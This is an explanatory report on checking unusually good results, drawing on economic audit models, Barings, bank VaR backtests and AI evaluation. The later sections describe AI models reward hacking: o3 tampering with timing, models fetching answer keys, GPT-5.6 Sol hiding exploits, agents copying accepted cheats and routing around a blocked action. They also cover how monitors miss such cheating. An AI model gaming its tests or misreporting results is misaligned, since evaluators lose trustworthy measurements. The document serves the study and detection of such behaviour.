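*Incentives in Common Agency* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2001) extends the scheme to two principals who want different things from one agent. For example, a company's shareholders reward profits, and its regulator inspects compliance when profits are high. Another example is the US Congress, which often looks into a government agency after voters complain. Under the scheme, Congress would also have reason to look after an unusually good assessment by one of its own oversight bodies, the Congressional Budget Office or the General Accounting Office. *Principles versus principal* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2020) applies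 a later version to the chief executive of a polluting firm and adds clawbacks, which let the firm recover pay it has already given.

These benefits depend on assumptions. The 1999 scheme is the best one if the evidence on each task is separable and the agent's prudence is more than three times their risk aversion. Agents with constant absolute risk aversion, which is common in earlier multi-task models, don't meet the second condition because their prudence equals their risk aversion. When that condition fails, the principal may find it too expensive to make the audit attractive, and an agent who dreads the audit has a reason to avoid high scores. In the two-principal version, everyone must also agree beforehand on which task to check conditionally, and the principal responsible for the audits must commit to carrying them out.

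This literature contains little evidence from practice. In 2001, Sinclair-Desgagné mentioned an experiment in Delaware and Pennsylvania with safety inspections of a similar design and called its first results promising.

### Recent models point in both directions

A recent argument for leaving good performers alone comes from kidney transplants. Between 2007 and 2019, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme, flagged transplant centres whose patient survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a demanding review and could lose its Medicare contract. Outcomes improved, especially at weak centres, but some centres also removed high-risk patients from their waiting lists and turned down riskier kidneys.

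Akin and Heumann ask what the best flagging policy would have been in *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming* (2026). In their model, each centre has an underlying quality that the regulator cannot see. A centre can raise its survival rate by investing in care or by removing its sickest patients. Suppose 80 of a centre's 100 patients have a 95% chance of survival and the other 20 have a 70% chance, so its average survival rate is 90%. If the centre removes the 20, the average rises to 95% although nobody receives better care. The regulator sees only the average, and flagging a centre is costly for both the regulator and the centre.

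The best policy never flags centres above a certain quality. To make the strongest centre aim for 97% survival instead of 96%, the regulator would have to flag centres at 96% with some probability. It would also have to raise the probability at every lower survival rate, since otherwise weaker centres would aim lower. Only a few top centres would improve, but all the centres below them would be flagged more often. Akin and Heumann point out that roughly 40% of centres had no chance of being flagged in 2007–2015, which fits this result. Even under the best policy, the weakest centres remove too many patients and the strongest invest too little.

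This is weak evidence against investigating good results, because flagging in the model is only a penalty and the regulator learns nothing from it. The model excludes audits that would reveal how many patients a centre had removed. It even assumes that a centre that transplants nobody has a perfect survival rate and is safe from flagging, although a regulator with access to waiting lists would want to look at that centre first.

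Auditing high results works better than auditing low ones when people report their own figures and gain by exaggerating. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider a regulator that gives out carbon permits according to what firms say they need, but can audit only some of the firms. The best policy sets a cutoff. A firm that asks for less than the cutoff receives a basic allowance equal to it and is never audited. Among firms that ask for more, the regulator chooses at random which to audit. An audited firm gets the full amount if the audit confirms its request and nothing if the request was false. The firms in this group that aren't audited get less than they requested, so an honest firm benefits from an audit.

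In other models, checks concentrate on the middle of the range. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, finds that a principal who can commit fully should leave efficient agents uninspected, inspect intermediate ones at random and exclude inefficient ones. Akin and Heumann describe a similar proposal for US transplant oversight. The top tier of centres would face no reviews, the two middle tiers would face them with probabilities of 10% and 50%, and the bottom tier would always face them.

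The recent paper *Disappointment Aversion, Corporate Standards, and Variance Analysis* departs from ordinary risk aversion by assuming that agents compare their results with a company standard and feel disappointed when they fall short. Under this assumption, the best policy is to investigate results that fall "significantly out of range".

### What carries over to AI models

The rule about tails does not transfer to an AI model, which draws no wage and cannot sensibly be placed above or below a risk aversion of 1/2. The rule may apply to engineers whose bonus depends on a metric, but it does not generally favour checking their good results. Logarithmic utility, a common textbook assumption about people, has a risk aversion coefficient of 1, which puts the audits on low results. For a large supplier with many contracts, the risk on any one of them may hardly matter. As risk aversion approaches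 zero, the inverse utility function approaches a straight line and the choice of tail stops affecting the cost.

Some reasons to investigate remain even when nobody minds risk. *Variance analysis and linear contracts in agencies with distorted performance measures* (Budde, 2007) studies a risk-neutral agent whose measured performance differs from the value of the work. In one example, a unit of effort creates value δ, which varies between 0 and 1 with conditions that only the agent observes. The same unit raises the measured result by h + δ, where h is a constant. For a team running an AI product, h could represent the part of its work that improves the dashboard without helping customers.

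If h is zero, pay based on the measure leads the agent to put in exactly the right effort, and the average surplus after the cost of effort is 0.167. If h is 10, the measure still rises and falls perfectly in step with value, but the surplus drops to 0.129, barely more than the 0.125 available from an agent who knows nothing about conditions. Effort now affects the measure so much that the principal must weaken the reward to prevent overwork, which gives the agent little reason to adapt to conditions.

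A principal who can also observe the effort can separate the two effects and restore the surplus to 0.167. Part of the pay then depends on how far the result is above or below what is expected from that much effort, so the principal needs an explanation for unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones. But in Budde's model the principal always has the extra information, and the model does not determine which results deserve a costly check.

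The argument about several tasks also partly applies. Checking the hidden task after a high score makes effort on the two tasks reinforce each other if the result of the check affects the reward, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. The prudence condition concerns whether this is the cheapest arrangement for the principal. For example, a developer buying a model from a supplier could inspect security and readability whenever the pass rate is unusually high, and make part of the payment depend on the results.

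A model can also respond to checks through training, which doesn't require it to anticipate them. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose the coding assistant attempts 1,000 hard tasks in training and passes the tests on 200 of them, but in 50 of those passes it exploited a flaw in the tests (reward hacking). The developer has time to inspect 100 attempts. Inspecting only failures would find none of the 50, and training would reinforce them all. On average, a random sample of 100 from all attempts would include 5 of them, and a random sample of 100 from the passes would include 25.

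This reason for checking high results is about information, not the cost of risky pay. The example breaks both of the model's assumptions about signals, because a pass may be evidence of cheating and the flaw that inflates the score also appears on inspection. The developer should inspect failures too, since a faulty test can also reject correct programs, and those will be among the 800 failures.

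If a check on high results can only lower the reward, it encourages results just below the level that triggers it. A supplier that knows the customer investigates every pass rate above 86% may aim for 85%, and a training process that penalises scores above a limit may produce a model that stays just below it. In the permit model, the regulator avoids this by granting honest firms their full request after an audit. An operator could similarly credit a confirmed improvement in full and investigate some ordinary results at random. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in the timing of inspections. Those on announced dates encourage firms to work harder just beforehand and relax afterwards, while random ones may miss the cases where information is most valuable.

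Commitment to an audit matters when the agents are people or suppliers, because they respond to the checks they expect. After a good result, a principal may be tempted to skip the audit and save the fee, especially if the audit was only meant to encourage effort that the agent has already made. If agents foresee this, the planned audit loses its effect. An automatic alert with a named person responsible for the follow-up would be a more credible commitment than a general intention to look into good results.

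## How people and institutions check good news: experiments and records

People tend to check bad news more carefully than good news. In the economic models, by contrast, a principal who has decided to audit a result checks it with the same care either way.

### A medical test with one result for everyone

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this in 1992 with a sham medical test. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiment. Ditto and Lopez told participants that the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never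 changed colour, which was good news for those who thought green meant a deficiency and bad news for the rest.

The people who got bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished, and more of them tested themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more recent oddities, such as unusual sleep or food, that might have distorted the result. Ditto and several colleagues published further experiments in 1998 and 2003 that supported the same conclusion, though these came from the same research group.

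Rechecking only bad news changes which errors remain. Suppose a test gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, and 100 sick and 100 healthy people take it. If they all accept the first result, 10 sick people believe they are healthy and 10 healthy people believe they are sick. Now suppose everyone with bad news takes the test once more and believes the second result. Only 1 healthy person still gets a false diagnosis, but 9 of the 90 sick people whose first result was correct now get a false all-clear. There are still 20 errors in total, but 19 of them are now sick people who believe they are healthy. A team that reruns a safety test only when its model fails likewise gets more false passes and fewer false failures, provided that the test's errors are random.

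Part of the participants' behaviour may have been reasonable, because most people expect to be healthy and a surprising result deserves a closer look. If surprise were the whole explanation, monitoring teams would have little to worry about, since staff would check the coding assistant's 93% week harder than its less surprising 73% week. But if people go easy on results they like, staff will check the 93% less. The strip experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, because the bad result was both unwelcome and unexpected.

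No accounting experiment appears to have randomly given managers favourable or adverse budget variances of the same size and recorded who investigates. The nearest evidence from businesses comes from online product experiments, which a later section covers. The sham test therefore supports a prediction about engineers and dashboards but does not show how large the effect would be. Engineers have less at stake than somebody waiting for a diagnosis, and many work from written procedures, but a team whose bonus depends on the pass rate also has a reason to hope for good results.

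### Hiding the direction until the checks are finished

Researchers have the same difficulty with their own data. Scientists who get an unwelcome result look for mistakes in the analysis and correct any they find. They often stop looking once the result seems right, even though other mistakes may still be pushing it in the direction they hoped for.

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist, and Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel-winning physicist, proposed blind analysis as a remedy in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. The method involves altering the data so that scientists do not know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends it for psychology, with a data manager altering the data and a separate analyst designing the analysis. The data manager reveals the real outcome only after the analyst has settled on a plan.

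A monitoring team could similarly alert an engineer that the coding assistant's pass rate had left its normal range, without saying whether it had risen or fallen. The engineer would then work through a fixed list: count the tasks scored, compare the mix of requests with the usual one, and run some programs already known to be correct or incorrect. If the testing software had discarded 56 timed-out tasks, the engineer would find 344 scored tasks instead of 400, and would have no reason to overlook the gap. The engineer would see whether the rate was 93% or 73% only after recording the findings.

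Hiding the direction of a change from the engineer who investigates it has practical limits. A real fall may be harming customers, so someone who knows the direction must be able to restore the previous version at once. The engineer may also guess the direction from complaints or from reading a few of the programs. Blinding only affects how people examine a result they have already chosen to examine, so it does nothing about a good week that triggers no alert. The case for the method rests mainly on reasoning and on its use in physics, so it is hard to estimate how many extra errors a monitoring team would find.

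### Chicago classrooms with unexpected score jumps

Some institutions search good results for faults. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had cheated on standardised tests, for example by changing pupils' answers afterwards. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the US economics research organisation NBER, explains why teachers might cheat. In California, teachers at schools with large gains could receive up to $25,000 in merit pay, and in other states all staff at a failing school had to reapply for their jobs.

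A large gain alone proves little, since a good teacher produces one too. Jacob and Levitt therefore combined two kinds of evidence. One is a jump in scores that disappears the next year. Let r₁ be the rank of a class's average gain this year among all classes, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and r₂ the rank of the same pupils' gain in the following year. The measure is

r₁² + (1 − r₂)².

If a teacher inflates this year's scores, the pupils' gain next year is measured from a level they never reached, so it looks poor. If their gains rank at r₁ = 0.99 this year and r₂ = 0.02 the next, the measure is 1.94 out of a possible 2. Pupils who had an excellent teacher and then an average one might have ranks of 0.99 and 0.5, for a measure of 1.23. A typical class has a measure of 0.5.

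The other evidence comes from the answer sheets. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, so the algorithm looks for blocks of identical answers that would be unlikely given how those pupils normally perform. It also measures how similar the pupils' answers are overall, and whether the similarity is concentrated on a few questions. Finally, it looks for pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

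Jacob and Levitt estimated how common cheating is by relying on the two kinds of evidence being nearly unrelated in honest classrooms. Suppose 500 of 10,000 classrooms are in the top 5% for suspicious answers. If nobody cheated, about 5% of those 500, or 25, would also be in the top 5% for the score measure. If 110 are, cheating probably explains most of the extra 85. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. The figure is a minimum because a careful cheater may leave no suspicious answers.

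*Catching Cheating Teachers*, a companion paper, tested the algorithm on new data. In spring 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Some were suspected of cheating, others had made large gains but had normal answer sheets, and a third group was chosen at random. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, while the other two groups kept their gains.

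The Chicago work is the most useful evidence in this section for a team running an AI model. The researchers screened every classroom instead of starting from known scandals, and the retest included classrooms whose good results were probably real. The work shows that an inspector can tell real gains from false ones by using details that the total score leaves out. In the terms of the economic models, this is an upper-tailed audit meant to find false results.

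An AI team can also run its retest sooner. The Chicago score measure requires the following year's results, whereas an engineer can give the coding assistant new tasks the same afternoon and read the programs it writes. The 4–5% estimate can't be applied to AI monitoring, because it is a share of all classrooms rather than of those with large gains. It also describes people responding to rewards, whereas many false rises in a pass rate would involve no cheating.

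### The profits that Barings did not question

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after its head trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost more money than the bank had. The Board of Banking Supervision carried out the official inquiry, and the government published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) that July. Hansard (1995), the official record of the British Parliament, contains the finance minister Kenneth Clarke's account of the findings.

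Leeson was supposed to be doing arbitrage, buying a contract on one exchange and selling the same contract on another where it cost slightly more. For example, he might buy a contract on the Japanese stock index at 19,000 in Osaka and sell one at 19,010 in Singapore. The 10-point gap is the profit before fees, whichever way the index moves. The risk is small, but so is the profit, because other traders can see the same gap and close it.

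Leeson reported enormous profits from this business. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that at one point Barings managers acknowledged that it brought in over 60% of the revenue of the bank's derivatives operations worldwide. In reality he was making large unauthorised bets and hiding the losses in secret accounts. The Independent gave the inquiry's figures for each period:

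| Period | Leeson's actual loss |
|---|---|
| 1993 | £21 million |
| First half of 1994 | £93 million |
| Second half of 1994 | £92 million |
| January and February 1995 | £619 million |

Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses. According to Hansard, the inquiry concluded that managers should have viewed Leeson's profits as "abnormal and questionable" and examined them closely long before the collapse. An investigation at the end of 1994 might have saved the bank. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts the hidden losses at just over £200 million on that date and the group's capital at about £350 million. Two months later the losses had reached £827 million.

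An alert on high profits might not have been enough. If Barings had compared Leeson's profits only with his own past profits, the baseline would have been false too, because he started hiding losses almost as soon as he arrived in 1992. A useful baseline would have been what arbitrage of that size could plausibly earn. Someone also had to be responsible for following up the alert, and the inquiry found that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994. An explanation from his managers would not have been enough either, because they did not understand the business, although the inquiry thought the Bank of England, the regulator, was entitled to rely on what they told it about the profits. Gordon Brown, then an opposition politician, pointed out in the same debate that senior executives' pay depended heavily on derivatives profits.

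Barings also ignored many warning signs. It lent more than £300 million, supposedly to clients in Singapore, against collateral of only about £31 million, and no one asked why. Leeson controlled the office that processed his own trades, and the bank did not act on its internal auditors' 1994 advice to change that. The inquiry shows that managers can accept implausible profits for years even when other evidence points to a problem, but it does not show that unexamined good news alone destroyed Barings.

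Barings is also a biased sample of one, because the inquiry happened only after the bank collapsed. Suppose 100 trading desks report unusually high profits in a year and 3 of them are fraudulent. Those 3 may lead to public inquiries and books, while nobody writes about the 97 that had found a good strategy or been lucky. Somebody who knew only the famous cases would conclude that unusually high profits are nearly always false. Clarke made a related point when he told Parliament, "I have hindsight. The board has hindsight."

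### Bank risk models with too few bad days

Six months after the Barings inquiry reported, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, published a test of banks' risk models that has a one-sided threshold. Large banks estimate each day how much they could lose on their trading, usually as value at risk (VaR). At the 99% level, VaR is a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. In a backtest, the bank compares each day's forecast with what happened and counts the exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its VaR.

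The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts banks into zones by their number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days. The Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version dated January 2022, works the same way. A bank with 0 to 4 exceptions is in the green zone, and its capital requirement uses a multiplier of 1.50. The multiplier rises to 1.70 at 5 exceptions and reaches 2.00 at 10 or more, when the regulator may also forbid the model. A bank has to explain every exception, but it doesn't have to explain having none.

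A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. If the days are independent, the probability of none at all is

0.99^250 ≈ 0.081, or about 8%.

One clean year is unusual but not alarming. If the model is correct, the probability of two in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The table compares a correct model with one that is far too cautious. Under the cautious model, the bank's losses should exceed VaR on only 1 day in 1,000.

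| Trading days without an exception | Probability if the model is correct | Probability if it is far too cautious | How many times likelier under the cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.1% | 78% | 10 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 92 |
| 750 | 0.05% | 47% | 890 |

The Basel Committee probably left clean records alone because of the purpose of the test. Regulators want banks to hold enough capital, and a bank that overstates its risk holds more than it needs. Fear of false alarms does not explain the choice. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that a correct model will have 5 or more exceptions in 10.8% of years, and so attract a higher capital requirement by bad luck. A rule that queried every year without exceptions would query correct models less often, in 8.1% of years.

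Before the financial crisis, banks reported very few exceptions, which are days when losses exceed Value-at-Risk (VaR). Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks and found 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days, against an expected 74. Manganelli, an economist at the European Central Bank, had earlier discussed a similar pattern at US banks in a set of conference slides, *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (2001). He suggested the regulator's "asymmetric penalties" as one possible cause. A bank that raises its VaR avoids exceptions but must hold more capital.

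In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five large US banks before and during the financial crisis. A bank's daily loss should exceed its value at risk (VaR) on about 1 day in 100, and each such day is called an exception. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice the loss that they actually exceeded on 1 day in 100. During the crisis, all five had significantly more exceptions than they should have, and the exceptions came in clusters. These errors largely cancelled out over the whole period, so the overall exception rate was not significantly different from 1% for four of the five banks.

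Fee income explains part of the clean record. The banks counted fees and commissions in their daily trading results, while VaR covered only changes in the value of what they held. The extra income made exceptions rarer without improving the forecasts. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that fees could mask faults in a model, and later excluded them from the test. Most of the banks also estimated VaR from a long stretch of past data, about three years on average, so it responded slowly to changing markets. That helps explain why the forecasts were too low when the crisis began.

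An alert on long clean records would have given somebody a reason to look for both problems while markets were calm. It might not have made much difference in the crisis, because a bank could have found the fee income, removed it from the test and left its slow forecasts unchanged. Canadian results also suggest that excess caution does not always turn into excess risk. In a student paper, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng (2010) counted 47 exceptions at five banks in 4,340 days around the financial crisis, close to the expected 43.

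For AI teams, the backtest is most relevant to metrics that track rare harms. Suppose an AI agent normally deletes a file without permission in 1% of its tasks, and reviewers check 250 tasks a month. One month with no such deletions means little, but two in a row are a good reason to test whether the reviewers can still detect them. A team that judges each month separately would never see a reason to run that test. The independence assumption matters here too, because a month of very similar tasks provides less evidence than the number of tasks suggests.

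The current Basel rules also include a test that can fail a risk model for overstating risk as well as for understating it. For each trading desk, the bank compares the daily profits and losses calculated by its risk model with those from its main pricing system. The two series must rise and fall together and have similar distributions. If the correlation between their rankings is below 0.70, or the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is above 0.12, the desk can no longer use its own model to set capital. A risk model that doubled every gain and loss would pass the correlation test but could fail the distribution test, even though it made the desk look riskier than it was.

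Another Basel rule prevents missing data from improving a bank's record. If the bank cannot calculate its VaR or profit for a day, that day counts as an exception. Under the same rule, the coding assistant's discarded tasks would count as failures, and the false rise to 93% would disappear.

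## Tests of AI models in which an unusually good score was false

AI developers and outside evaluators usually test models by setting them tasks and scoring the results with software. Reward hacking can inflate those scores, so some evaluators look for a fault when a score is unusually high, as Barings failed to do with Leeson's profits.

### High scores as an alarm in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes false scores that staff found by reading the runs with anomalously high scores. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, ran some of these tests on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks such as making a program run faster. In one example, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timing, so the program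 appeared to take almost no time, less than any legitimate program would need.

High scores exposed cheating in three groups of tasks. METR then read every run on those tasks, including those with ordinary or poor scores, and found far more cases. The alarm for high scores had missed failed attempts to cheat because they don't produce high scores.

An operator measuring the true pass rate can ignore failed attempts to cheat, because they already count as failures, but ignoring them when measuring how often a model tries to cheat gives a figure that is much too low. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a later example. In March 2026, Anthropic reported 18 attempts by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, a web-search test. Only two succeeded, so an alarm on high scores could have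 found at most two.

METR could not use the alarm on HCAST, another of its test sets. Many HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, and no score can exceed 1, so an honest pass and a dishonest one get the same score. For those runs, METR had a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the record of each run and report suspected cheating.

METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score alarm found three of the five known cases, including one that the reviewing model missed. The reviewing model found four, including two that the alarm missed.

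The calculation that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. The reviewer found two of the three cases that the alarm caught. If the four cases it found in total were also two-thirds of all cases, there were 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6. The two methods together found five, so they would have missed one. The true number could easily be higher, because the sample is tiny and subtle cheating may be hard for either method to detect. METR thought it might have significantly underestimated the amount of cheating.

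Both methods also raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose runs for its staff to read. That worked in 2025 partly because models often described their plans openly. METR expected this review to get harder, because telling a clever shortcut from a cheat can require detailed knowledge of the task.

In a small pilot, OpenAI applied METR's classifier to o3's private reasoning on 2,752 past queries. It sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about cheating. But 10 random cases are too few to show how often the classifier missed such reasoning.

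A rise in the overall pass rate can reveal cheating on pass-or-fail tasks, but only if the cheating is common. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs. In the coding assistant's weekly sample of 400 tasks, that would be about three tasks. Even if all three would otherwise have failed, the pass rate would rise by only 0.7 points, about a third of a standard error. On RE-Bench, where o3 could read the whole scoring program, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or at least 30% of runs. If the assistant cheated on a random 30% of its tasks and always got away with it, its pass rate would be

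0.70 × 80% + 30% = 86%,

which only just reaches a limit three standard errors above the baseline.

### Audits of benchmarks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has collected examples of cheating on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. CAISI judges a solution by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a written rule, because an unintended solution may mean the benchmark is measuring something other than the skill it was designed for. Unintended solutions also make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions gets a lower score than one that doesn't.

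Internet access is one source of false passes. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, some models found information about later versions of the software in its stored history.

Evaluators can correct such results afterwards if they have a record of each run. SWE-bench's organisers publish these records, so outsiders could assess how much the history loophole had affected the rankings, as NIST describes. CAISI built software to search its own records and found several cases in which models had successfully cheated on coding and cybersecurity tests. Evaluators can also look for loopholes before a benchmark goes into use by having coding agents try to score without doing the tasks.

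Rogero reports a larger audit from June 2026, in which Cursor, a coding tool company, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. At that rate, a model with a pass rate of 70% would have worked out its own solution for about 26% of the tasks.

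The model might have been able to solve more than 26% by itself, since it might have managed some of those whose fixes it looked up. The reviewing model may also have misjudged some runs. A working programmer who finds and uses an existing fix has done nothing wrong, so the score is false only as a measure of the ability to write fixes that nobody has written before.

A model can also get a false score without breaking any rule. In a 2018 study that Rogero describes, researchers trained a model to identify pneumonia in chest scans. The model learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and some hospitals had much more pneumonia than others. It therefore did well on scans from familiar hospitals and much worse on scans from unfamiliar ones. A second model checking for cheating would probably have found none, but a test at a new hospital would have exposed the fault.

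Telling a model not to cheat has had little effect. METR gave o3 one RE-Bench task with several versions of the instructions and ran each version 20 times:

| Addition to the instructions | Share of runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

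With 20 runs per version, a figure near 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the differences are not evidence that any of the additions helped. Closing one loophole does not always help either. When Alibaba's Qwen model team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Of the studies that Rogero compares, two found that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models in Cursor's study and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. A third found that more capable models cheat less. NIST warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. MIRI argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which gives it a reason to collect alarming cases. The survey is useful for its range of examples,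 but it doesn't show what share of high scores are false.

### Time horizons under different scoring rules

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, illustrates how much a few false successes can change a result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, not the time the model spends on it. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the probability of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

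That crossing point can be very sensitive to the results on long tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through these two points, with each doubling of length as one step, crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If cheating raises the second figure to 65%, the curve becomes much flatter and crosses 50% at about 150 hours, so a gain of 20 points on the long tasks multiplies the time horizon by about 13.

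METR normally counts cheating as failure. Models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check them before METR calculates the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, the model hid exploits in work it submitted partway through a task to find out what the secret tests contained.

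METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The table also includes two figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. These figures are less reliable because this AI-generated news article takes them from an unnamed observer and defines the time horizon incorrectly.

| How cheating runs count | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol (95% confidence interval) |
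|---|---|---|
| As failures | About 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out | Not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | About 13 hours | Over 270 hours |

Smith gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the GPT-5.4 figures are right, GPT-5.4 ranks behind that model under METR's usual scoring rule and ahead of it when cheating counts as success.

None of the three rules gives the model's true ability. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success overestimates the model unless it could have done every such task honestly. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which made the confidence interval very wide. If some cheating escaped detection, even 11.3 hours may be too high.

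METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. Since May 2026 it had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Checking an implausible result against other evidence works as long as progress is steady, but it would also lead an evaluator to doubt a real jump in ability. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

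### How an accepted cheat spreads among agents

Many AI agents now work in teams and read each other's work, so a false success that nobody questions can become an example for other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A perfect result on these problems is nearly always a sign of cheating.

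Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 whose members shared a file of each other's code. Software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

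Those two figures probably exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because chance did not decide which of these agents saw one. Problems that are easy to cheat on produce both more cheats to copy and more agents who would have cheated anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the file contained:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
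|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large. The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

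Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a line to the file explaining that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file (34%) also cheated. Vaid describes this as little protection in one place and partial protection in another, and the second description fits the figures better. Rejected cheats stayed in the file, where they still showed other agents how to pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting them would stop the spread.

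When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. For an operator, checking a surprising success is therefore more useful before other agents have seen it than after.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On average, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in each round, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. An operator who recalculated the baseline after each round might see only a series of modest improvements.

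Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But the habit did not always last. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39%, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is unclear how often such a chain starts in a real business.

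### Rates of misbehaviour that look too good

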